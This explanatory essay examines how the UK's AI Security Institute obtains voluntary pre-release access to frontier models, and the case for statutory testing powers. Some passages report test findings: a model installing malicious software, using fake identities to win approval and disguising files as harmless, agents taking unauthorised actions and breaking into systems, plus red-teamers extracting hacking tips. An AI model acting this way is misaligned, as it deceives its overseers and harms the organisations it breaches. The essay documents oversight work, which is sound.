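# Trusted partner or regulator: how the UK government gets access to frontier AI models for testing

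## What the AI Security Institute does and what it has no power to do

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests the most capable AI models, often before their public release. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. The models belong to private companies, most of them American, which give AISI access by agreement because no British law requires them to. Ministers have defended this arrangement by saying it gives AISI unusually good access, while a committee of MPs and several policy groups want Parliament to give AISI a legal right to test the models.

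A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. One such model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, so its developer (the company that trains it, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI) cannot list all its abilities in advance and discovers them largely by testing. Before AISI existed, most of that testing took place inside the companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave two reasons for bringing in a public body: nobody outside the companies could verify their results, and tests that touch on national security require sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

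### What a test before release examines

Pre-deployment access lets AISI test a model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. AISI's researchers use this access partly to look for dangerous capabilities. They give the model tasks, such as finding a weakness in software or working through a weapons-related problem in biology or chemistry, and measure how far it gets. They want to learn whether the model would make it appreciably easier for someone to carry out an attack.

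Safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, need separate tests. They consist of training that makes the model refuse certain requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers. Testers try to get round them. The tests in the department's 2023 plan ranged from attacks on the whole system, some automated and some written by hand, to close examination of single components. Capability tests and safeguard tests call for different versions of the same model. Testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses a request, so capability tests work best with the restrictions off, while safeguard tests are most useful on the version that customers will get.

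AISI also studies autonomous behaviour, or what a model does during a long task with little supervision. Its researchers test whether the model can deceive its operators, copy itself to other machines, carry out AI research unaided or evade attempts to control it. In August 2026, Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* described one such test of Anthropic's model Mythos. The model reportedly tried to install malicious software, created fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to make them look harmless, all without specific instructions to do so. The researchers halted the exercise after about an hour.

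Such results come from controlled conditions. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced a survey of AISI's findings, warned against treating them as an assessment of current real-world risks. AISI does not certify any model as safe because, as its founding paper acknowledged, evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or establish that its safeguards work.

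The developer, not AISI, decides whether a model goes on sale. In *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, a written answer to Parliament in April, technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said that AISI assesses safeguards and suggests mitigations, and that it had tested more than 30 models so far. Developers do not have to follow the suggestions. Companies told MPs later in the year that they would not release an unsafe model, but according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the evidence showed that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

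### Origins, home and resources

AISI grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI safety summit that Rishi Sunak's government held at Bletchley Park in early November 2023. At the summit, governments and leading developers agreed that governments would help test new models before and after release. This was a political understanding and created no legal duty. AISI's founding paper said that developers would remain responsible for testing their own systems and fixing what they found, while government would add evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". AISI would also open channels for sharing information with companies and other governments "on a voluntary basis". The agreements under which individual developers now give AISI early access are also voluntary.

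The department wrote in the founding paper that the Institute "is not a regulator" and would not determine government regulation. Its findings would inform any rules ministers chose to make.

Ministers have changed AISI twice since then, both times by announcement. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave it its current name and a narrower remit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* focused on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and dropped bias and freedom of speech, although bias had been an evaluation priority in 2023. In July 2026 the government broke up the department. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AISI passed to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. AISI's website still named the old department in late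 November. Neither change needed an Act of Parliament, because no Act had set up AISI or fixed its duties.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is large for a body of its kind. It says it has £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. When its *Fourth progress report* appeared in May 2024, the technical team had just passed 30. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's funding, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The £500 million reported after the Budget of autumn 2026 also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and the government did not say when announcing it how much AISI will get.

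Some of the institute's leaders used to work at AI developers. Pawan Mudigonda, a research director, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, the vice-chair, led the governance team at OpenAI. Hiring from developers is one way for a government to get the expertise it needs to test frontier models. It also gives the institute a closer relationship with developers than most inspectors have with the firms they inspect.

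### What AISI cannot require

AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) make this point in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, although they think the institute has been highly effective. AISI therefore had no legal right of its own to insist on access when the Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from new American models in autumn 2026.

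The Institute also cannot demand documents, such as a developer's internal test results, its record of incidents or an account of how it trained the model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, listed ten gaps in the British framework, including no statutory powers for access to models, no safety evidence before release and no mandatory incident reporting.

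AISI also cannot delay a release. If it finds a serious weakness the day before a launch, it can tell the developer and ministers, but the committee found that Britain lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment, so ministers, like AISI, could only try to persuade the developer. AISI cannot penalise a developer that refuses it a model, or sends one too late for useful work, because the developer has breached no statutory duty on testing.

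All this follows from successive governments' preference for regulating AI at the point of use, through the bodies that already oversee each field, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data and Ofcom for online safety. That works tolerably for a hospital's diagnostic tool, but much less well for a general-purpose model in pre-deployment testing, which nobody outside the developer is using yet. A British statute would not by itself overcome the limits of UK jurisdiction. As the committee acknowledged, most of the advanced models are developed abroad, by firms with headquarters in the United States and China.

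### The promised law

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Its first King's Speech, the address in which a government lists its planned laws, repeated the aim in looser words. According to ControlAI, a campaign group, the government also promised to turn AISI from an advisory into a statutory body, in its response to a review called the AI Opportunities Action Plan. No bill followed in that session of Parliament, and the next King's Speech, in May 2026, again had none. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) found AI scattered across sector-specific reforms, including a bill to let firms try out new products in controlled conditions. Pressure rose that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Narayan,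 by then minister for AI, said in August that the government would consider binding rules if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported. In a September letter to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, he kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and in October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that has long wanted statutory powers, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that she saw no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. On 18 November the Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session, with a regulator separate from AISI. Twelve days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned MPs that AI might soon improve itself without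 human direction. He asked the companies to be transparent and to accept AISI's offer of independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers. Ministers plan to add provisions on AI incidents to it, but nothing in his announcement would give AISI a right to test a model. A private member's bill to ban superintelligent systems, which the MP Alex Sobel introduced in September, is not government policy. At the beginning of December 2026, the government had still not introduced a bill to create the binding regulation Labour promised in 2024.

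### Depth, timing and candour

A developer can give AISI generous access in one respect and limited access in another, though people on both sides of the argument speak as if AISI either has access or does not. It helps to consider three properties of access separately.

Depth of access refers to what testers may examine. A team that can only type questions into the finished product, as any customer could, has shallow access. AISI's researchers had deeper access in the tests that Eastern Eye described, where they worked with many of the public version's restrictions removed.

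The testing window is the time between AISI's first access to a model and the model's release. If it is short, researchers may find a flaw and leave the developer no time to repair it before release. The first evaluation results that AISI published, in May 2024, came from models that were already publicly available. Research Professional News reported that in the same month a Commons committee expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models.

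Candour means that developers volunteer information to testers without being asked. Anthropic disclosed this kind of information in summer 2026, though it did so to the general public. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), Anthropic reviewed its own cyber evaluations after OpenAI had reported a breach, and found that its models had compromised the infrastructure of three organisations. A tester with access only to the model could not have learned this.

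The three can vary independently. A developer might give AISI access to a model with every safeguard off, but only two days before launch, or give it access months ahead but keep quiet about a worrying result from its own lab. The distinction also matters for legislation, because a law can more easily require a company to hand over a specific item by a set date than require its scientists to volunteer their doubts.

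The trusted-partner view is that AISI learns most by cooperating with developers and having no power over them, because companies will share earlier and more openly with a partner what they would withhold from a regulator. The statutory-access view is that government testing needs a legal right of access, whichever body holds it, because a company that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it, narrow it or time it to suit a launch.

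## The case for testing as a trusted partner

Supporters of the trusted-partner view want outsiders to test AI companies' models by agreement, and they need not believe that the companies can police themselves. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Ministers have made most of the public case for testing by agreement. AISI's leaders and the developers have mainly described what each side gains from the work, and their accounts supply much of the evidence.

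### Narayan's evidence in July and his interview in August

Narayan, the AI minister, gave the Business and Trade Committee the fullest defence of this approach on 8 July 2026, shortly before Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not force companies to hand over their models before release. Narayan replied that legislation mattered less to him than making Britain about the best place in the world to check models for risks before deployment (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

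He then said that, to his knowledge, no country, at least outside the United States, had obtained pre-deployment access through a statute. He added that Britain was the only country outside the United States with such access to the closed models (those that customers can use but not download) of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He put this down to "state capacity", meaning the expertise that government had built up by working with the companies. He argued that anyone who wanted to replace that mechanism should have to show that the replacement would deliver the same outcome.

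Narayan said a statutory footing "might be a helpful improvement" at some point. When Maynard cited recent tests that AISI had run in a compressed period or could not complete, Narayan denied that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. But he called Britain's ability to access the models "very tenuous" and agreed that Britain could not stop a company releasing one. He added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either, so it had to make its infrastructure and institutions harder to attack, whatever happened to testing.

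Less than four weeks later, after that summer's disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, Narayan repeated the defence to Paul Sandle of Reuters. He said AISI had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that he cared more about protecting the public than "obsessing only with the mechanism". As in July, he did not rule out legislation. His position had softened a little since February. He had then told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had seen no reason to reform AISI's design to improve its access, though he would keep the question under review (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

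Ministers also present voluntary testing as an addition to existing law. Narayan described it that way in the Commons on 20 May, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds answered that AISI's pre-release analysis had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach.

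Narayan argues mostly from results. His side needs at least five premises to explain why cooperation should produce good access and why a legal power might spoil it. Ministers, AISI and the developers have stated some of these premises, and the others are reconstructed from what they have said.

### 1. The most useful things to know are not on any list

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 tests of agents, which are models that can use software tools and act over many steps. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the tests, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, including an attempt to use fake identities to get malicious code approved. A parliamentary drafter in 2024 would probably not have thought to write a duty to report that behaviour. AISI found it by giving the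 agents internet access, with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off, and observing what they did.

The premise that Parliament cannot write a useful duty because nobody knows in advance what to ask for is reconstructed here from several bodies, each of which has stated part of it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* discusses which systems to test, when to test them and for which risks, but says it is starting a conversation, not making firm recommendations. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that participants at a RUSI event complained that the field had no shared definitions and concluded that a definitive regulatory model was not yet the priority. In April, Narayan attributed the preference for regulating AI at the point of use to its wide range of applications.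 Drafting is also a problem because, as eWEEK pointed out, any compulsory test would have to specify whether it covered the model alone or the model with its tools, passwords and network access.

Ministers have been more willing to legislate once they can identify a specific harm. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that government regulates better when it can talk about particular risks. He gave the example of models that can create child sexual abuse material, for which the government had decided to spell out developers' criminal liability.

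All this counts against a statute that lists what developers must hand over. Parliament could instead let testers demand anything they reasonably thought relevant to a model's dangers. Testers would still have to know what to ask for, and sometimes only the scientists who saw a result know that it looked odd. A broad power would therefore reduce the problem, but testers would sometimes depend on those scientists to volunteer what they know.

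### 2. Staff speak freely to people who cannot penalise them

The argument depends on this premise more than on any other, but it is also a reconstruction, because defenders of voluntary access imply it without stating it. Their reasoning would be roughly that a company's researcher will tell AISI more, and sooner, than she would tell a regulator. If she mentions to a regulator that a model behaved strangely in an unpublished test, she may start an investigation, whereas mentioning it to a fellow researcher at AISI may lead to a joint experiment.

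Some evidence supports testing as a trusted partner. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and it describes the collaborations as voluntary. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the American think tank CEPA, credits AISI's hiring from Google DeepMind and other developers with helping to build trust. (Its author held a policy fellowship named after Google, and AISI tests Google's models.) Such close ties need checks against conflicts of interest, and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his early investment in Anthropic after joining to avoid one.

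The chief scientist of the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote on its website that most employees and leaders at AI companies mean well, but that market forces constantly press them to put speed before caution. This can be read as support for the trusted-partner approach, since well-meaning people might tell a sympathetic colleague about a problem. But if commercial pressure keeps them quiet, it will continue to do so whether or not AISI can fine anyone.

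The case for a trusted partner assumes that developers share more with a tester that cannot penalise them. That is true only if fear of penalties matters more to them than commercial secrecy or fear of a leak to a rival. Their scientists also have to be free to talk without a lawyer clearing each conversation, and they have to regard AISI as harmless, although it briefs the security agencies and ministers, who could ask Parliament for new rules. But The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. AISI had by then spent two and a half years without any power to penalise a developer, so something other than fear of AISI seems to stop the companies from sharing that information.

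### 3. Developers gain from the tests

Supporters of this approach can cite security improvements that companies made after AISI tested their models. Xander Davies leads AISI's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. His team recently needed about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. He told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back: "They actually strengthen their system with us." Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all of them were fixed before launch. NIST, the American government's standards agency, likewise said that OpenAI and Anthropic had made concrete security improvements after evaluations by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation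 (CAISI).

A company can hire its own red team, but not one with the intelligence services' knowledge. AISI's founding paper emphasised this advantage, and Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in May 2026, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) makes a similar point, crediting governments with deep expertise in fields such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls work with the two bodies key to the company's mission and recalls that OpenAI was among the first to sign voluntary agreements. Jade Leung, who designed many of AISI's early tests, sounded more like a supplier than an inspector in TIME's *Jade Leung* (2024), where she called the institute "the best single place that you could go to" for an evaluation.

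These accounts are partly promotional. A company gains some public credit by announcing that it cooperates with a government laboratory, and AISI has reasons to report satisfied partners. Still, the repairs were real, and they give developers a reason to work with AISI again.

The strength of that motive depends on how much it costs the developer to act on a finding. Blocking a newly discovered trick is often cheap, but a finding that delayed a launch by two months would be expensive. The developer's interest would then conflict with the public's when the public most needed the test. The tests also have to offer something that the developer cannot get from another government. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI proposes that the US federal government lead the testing of the most advanced systems, through a stronger CAISI, within a national framework set by federal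 legislation. OpenAI is thus a voluntary partner of AISI while asking for a law at home. Its proposal also suggests that it might turn first to the US government for expert testing if it had to choose.

### 4. Informal arrangements change as fast as models do

Ministers were making a similar argument within weeks of AISI's opening. In November 2023 Viscount Camrose, then minister for AI, told the Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee that AI policy above all needed "adaptiveness", the ability to adapt and make decisions quickly (*Large language models*, 2023). He was explaining why the government had disbanded the AI Council, not discussing AISI's powers. He thought the expert panel's quarterly meetings had slowed the whole department down. Narayan applied the idea to regulation in February 2026, telling the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "static forms of regulation" might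 not suit the way the technology was heading. Leung told The New York Times that the speed of the technology, compared with that of governments, keeps her up at night.

Anthropic's work with AISI shows the benefit of a flexible arrangement. It began with what Anthropic calls initial consultations and grew into a continuing partnership, with testers working on the company's systems at various stages of development. The two sides could widen the terms without an Act of Parliament. An Act passed at the start might have required only a single test just before release, because that was all anyone had tried.

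The flexibility of an informal agreement also lets a developer narrow its terms. AISI benefits overall only if developers keep wanting more scrutiny as their models become more valuable and their rivals get closer, which such an agreement can't guarantee.

Narayan's own evidence in February casts doubt on another assumption in the premise, that law has to be slow. The government had noticed that some AI chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, which places duties on internet platforms. It sought permissive powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to let ministers bring those chatbots within the rules when needed. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government wanted to be able to move very fast. Parliament could give a testing body a similar power, setting out the duty in the Act and leaving the details of each test to rules that ministers could revise.

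### 5. The main developers are American

Narayan reminded the Business and Trade Committee that none of the companies was British "from an incorporation or training point of view", and he accepted that this limited what the government could do. He did not say that a British order would fail, though that is easy to infer. A company in San Francisco could fight the order in court, delay its British launch or ask Washington to intervene. If AISI offers the company free expert testing, the company has much less reason to do any of these things.

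The supporters' best example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. AISI published findings six days after the announcement. A British law that applied to products on sale in Britain might not have covered Mythos, since Anthropic was not selling it to the public.

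The premise is weaker for products that do go on sale. American companies that serve British users already have to obey British law, including, as Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, rules on data protection and, for many chatbots, online safety. A developer that wanted British customers would have something to lose by defying an order. Narayan also told the committee that many of the people behind Google's Gemini models work at DeepMind in King's Cross, London, so not all the work is done abroad. The premise therefore holds only if the British market is worth less to a company than the trouble of complying, and nobody has estimated either.

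The case also depends on the invitation working even when the American government would prefer that it didn't. Narayan acknowledged that doubt in October, saying in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### From good access to better access

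Even if AISI's access in the summer of 2026 was as good as Narayan said, that shows only what a well-staffed institute can get by asking. The weakest inference in the trusted-partner view is that the same institute would get less if it, or some other body, could also insist on access.

Narayan's two facts do not save the argument. If no country outside the United States has obtained early access by statute, there is no case to compare with Britain's, and that absence is no more evidence against a law than for one. AISI's success may also owe more to its scientists and budget than to its lack of powers, as Narayan suggests when he credits state capacity. AISI would still have those scientists after Parliament passed an Act. A law could also leave the voluntary agreements in place and matter only when a developer refused access, so it need not be the "switch" from one mechanism to another that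 Narayan described.

Developers have also been cooperating in the knowledge that legislation is possible. Labour promised it in its 2024 manifesto, and Narayan left the option open in both July and August. Some developers may have been generous with access partly to avoid a statute, and to that extent the prospect of compulsion helped secure it.

Supporters of the voluntary arrangement have to explain how adding a legal power to require testing would do damage. Developers would still gain from testing, because fixing a flaw is worth just as much to a company that had no choice about the test. The power would slow testing only if Parliament wrote the law badly. The more serious risks are that American companies or the US government would resist, and that companies would be less candid with testers, which ministers have largely left unstated. The Commons committee's proposal for a regulator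 separate from AISI would partly address the worry about candour, since AISI would still be unable to impose penalties. But it would work only if the companies' staff believed that what they told AISI would not reach the regulator.

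## The case for a legal right to test

Most people who want a statutory access power think well of AISI. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work "invaluable" and wanted Britain to protect and strengthen the voluntary cooperation behind it. The committee also wanted a law. It said cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when a company and a public body disagree about a model's safety.

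Without a legal right to test, developers decide how much of each new model to let AISI see. A developer has least reason to share access when its own staff begin to suspect a serious fault, which is also when the public would most want someone else to examine the model. A legal right could be worth having even if it went unused for years, because developers would decide what to offer knowing that the state could insist on access.

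### Withdrawal

Voluntary access can fail simply because a developer refuses it. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised AISI access to their latest models before release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024). Six months after the Bletchley summit, the institute already described the voluntary agreements as fraying, citing reports that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the access it asked for.

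A company can refuse access in good faith. Its lawyers may worry about leaks, or a new chief executive may see less value in the arrangement than the last one did. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested making access a condition of operating in Britain, so that a company that refused would lose a market of nearly 70 million people.

Defenders of the present arrangement reply that companies already have reason not to refuse, since a company that does so loses free expert testing and invites awkward questions. As evidence that the arrangement works, they can also cite a minister's statement to the Commons in May 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. Supporters of a law can accept that and still object that the companies have so far engaged by choice.

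A harder problem for supporters of a legal right is that a developer's own government can also withdraw access. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until the controls ended on 1 July. Those controls cut off customers, not government testers, but the American block on foreign testing bodies that autumn raised the same difficulty. If a British statute had required access, the company would have had to disobey one of the two governments, and it would probably have obeyed its own. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other and not rely on commercial contracts. A legal right in Britain might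 give ministers more leverage in such a negotiation, but they would still need to negotiate.

### Narrowing

A developer can also agree to a test but limit what the testers examine. In 2024, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, access usually meant sending prompts to a model through an application programming interface, the connection that lets outside software use it. Testers could not inspect the model's training data. The institute thought this made it very hard to judge whether a model had unforeseen dangerous abilities, or whether the developer could have dealt with them during training.

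It also warned of a "bait-and-switch". Small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably and may override its safety features. AISI might therefore test one version in March while customers receive another in April, and its findings would apply only to the version no longer in use. In one respect a narrow test is worse than a refusal, because it can leave the public believing that the government has checked the product.

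Companies can also be narrow in what they test for. Many of the evaluators the institute interviewed said current practice suited companies better than it suited the public or regulators. Commercial incentives led the big companies to test for performance, and for failures that would embarrass them, before problems that affect society more.

The institute proposed a power to require models, their training data and the accompanying documents, including information on energy use, water use and labour practices. That goes well beyond what AISI needs to test for security risks. In 2026 the Commons committee asked for independent evaluators to have "meaningful access" to high-risk systems and for a fresh assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially, the Society for Computers & Law reported. Reassessment would directly address the bait-and-switch.

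Supporters of the trusted-partner model reply that access has deepened since 2024 without any law. AISI has worked with non-public tools and with models whose restrictions the developers had largely removed, and a company facing a statutory minimum might offer only that minimum. Lawyers could also argue for months over the word "meaningful". But access has improved unevenly, and AISI still lacked information about training two years after the Ada Lovelace Institute complained about this.

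### Timing

The developer sets the launch date, so it can keep a promise of pre-deployment access and still leave testers too little time. Suppose a proper test of a model's hacking ability takes ten working days and the testers get five. They must drop half the work or do all of it badly, and if they find a flaw on the fourth day, the developer must postpone the launch or release the model with the flaw. The developer may not have intended to leave so little time. For example, its engineers may have finished late when a rival's launch was a week away.

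A right of access alone would not solve the problem, because a company could comply just before launch. Parliament would also have to set a minimum testing period or give someone the power to delay release. This helps to explain why the main proponents ask for control over releases as well as access. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that testing means little unless someone has a statutory power to refuse approval. It compared the existing system to one in which a drug company sets the standards for its own trials and no regulator can keep the drug off the market. The Commons committee wants a regulator that can delay or prohibit deployment and pause high-risk training and testing. It also wants safeguards to apply during development, which would make the last few days before launch matter less.

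A demand that includes delay gives critics more to object to. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Smith argues that Britain needs fast access to foreign models, partly to find and repair weaknesses in its own software. The figures show that developers sometimes launch elsewhere first, but they are a poor guide to how many releases a testing law would delay or prevent. Britain's 7% arose without such a law, and the gap between Britain and the EU may reflect many other European rules.

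Some peers proposed "last resort" powers to shut down data centres or AI systems that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life. Mondaq (2026) reported that the Cabinet Office rejected the idea, telling BBC News that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" because blocking a system in the UK would not prevent its development or misuse abroad. This is a much stronger argument against a power to stop a model than against a power to test one. If a dangerous model is going to be developed anyway, the people defending British hospitals and banks benefit from learning early what it can do.

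### Who volunteers

Even if every agreement worked perfectly, AISI would test only the models that developers offered. A developer that has spent heavily on safeguards, and expects AISI to find a few problems it can fix cheaply, gains by inviting AISI in. One that has rushed, and suspects that a thorough test would reveal an expensive problem, gains by staying away or submitting a less risky model. Economists call this adverse selection. AISI's findings would then represent the careful companies better than the industry as a whole. The government's count of more than 30 models tested does not rule this out, because it contains no information about the models AISI never saw.

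Even without legal compulsion, a nervous developer might agree to a test if customers and ministers took a refusal as a sign of trouble. This works only if outsiders know who has refused. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the next government to name publicly any developer that did not submit its models for testing before deployment. Ministers could do that without an Act of Parliament. But a list of names would be less useful against a company that submitted its model late or allowed only a shallow test, because that company would still have submitted its model.

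The selection problem is worst among companies that have no relationship with AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are cheap and easy to adopt but hard to control once released, so testing them before release is especially valuable. But a British legal right to test would be difficult to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in Britain, so it may do little to solve this part of the problem. A law would do most good with developers that want British customers but care little what AISI thinks of them. According to the minister's account in May, few or no frontier developers fit that description, though new companies may reach the frontier.

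Outsiders also hear only some of the concerns that staff have. According to the Society for Computers & Law, former employees told the Commons committee that commercial pressures, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns. These pressures would remain no matter how harmless AISI seemed. The committee proposed a protected channel for whistleblowers. An employee bound by a confidentiality clause would want that protection in law, because an agreement between AISI and her employer might not cover her.

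### Powers for AISI itself

Those who agree on a statutory access power disagree about who should hold it. One group would give it to AISI.

This differs from putting AISI on a "statutory footing", a phrase ministers have used for something much weaker. In January 2025 the government said it would do so to strengthen AISI's *voluntary* collaboration with developers, as the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) recorded. Such an Act could make AISI harder to abolish without obliging developers to do anything. When an MP asked that July whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark restated the government's preference for regulating most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

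In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that AISI and the sector regulators be able to compel access and block releases. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* goes further and would have AISI license developers before they train their most powerful models. AISI would then not have to ask a company for a model, because the company could not lawfully build one without satisfying AISI first. The LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) also proposed AISI as the "regulator of choice", arguing that it already has the technical expertise. The main attraction of making AISI the regulator is that the people who understood a finding could act on it, and the government would not have to recruit a second team from the same small pool of specialists.

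Lord Clement-Jones tried to add something similar to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). His new clause, in the August list of Lords amendments, would let AISI set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect the systems and their developers' practices, and require a company to correct failures, if necessary by suspending the system. Ministers would define a frontier system in regulations and set procedures for notice and appeal.

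AISI could use these powers only where a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential services. This limit was probably needed to fit the clause into a cyber security bill, but it meant AISI would need some evidence of what a model could do before it could inspect the model to find out. It might get that evidence from the developer's publications or from an earlier model, but companies that published less would be better protected from inspection. The clause also did not set how long before release an inspection should take place, leaving the timing problem largely to the regulations.

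Other peers proposed smaller roles for AISI in the same list. Lord Tarassenko wanted online services that rely on AI to follow AISI's guidance on managing security risks. Baroness Kidron would have let AISI bring a small but risky provider within the rules, and Baroness Harding would have let it request further reports after a cyber incident. None of these proposals would have given AISI access to models for testing. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reported that Lord Tarassenko based his amendments on that summer's break-ins by AI agents, including the July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

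This version looks like the worst way to legislate to anyone who holds the trusted-partner view, because company staff would know that the AISI researchers working with them on joint experiments had the power to suspend their product.

### A separate regulator

The second version gives the powers to a body other than AISI. The Ada Lovelace Institute has moved in this direction. In August 2025 it was asking what powers of intervention regulators would have under an AI bill and who would decide what "safe AI" means (MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025)). By July 2026 it wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when somebody identified a harm. The institute called AISI's technical capacity world-class but said its disconnection from regulatory action left a gap between finding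 a risk and preventing it (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)).

The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a similar institution in September for different reasons. It was concerned with AI's effects on people's rights across the whole supply chain, of which frontier testing was one part. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reported the committee's finding that regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor prevent the release of one that poses unacceptable risks. The committee proposed a single independent oversight body, set up by statute, to write codes of practice, impose transparency requirements and hear concerns about the use of AI. This body would supervise far more than the handful of companies that AISI deals with, so it would have to divide its attention between frontier testing and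 its other work.

In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave the clearest account of how a regulator and AISI would divide the work. Ministers, answerable to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the resulting requirements, including independent verification of developers' safety claims. The committee's reasons were partly constitutional. It said that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and who acts when a company breaches them. Narayan had said in October that if the British state cannot meaningfully control the technologies the country depends on, the people it represents cannot either (ITPro).

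The separation is also meant to address the worry about candour. An engineer at a developer could still mention an odd result to a contact at AISI, who would have no power over her company. If the company later refused to hand over a model, the regulator would demand it, so AISI would not have to threaten a partner.

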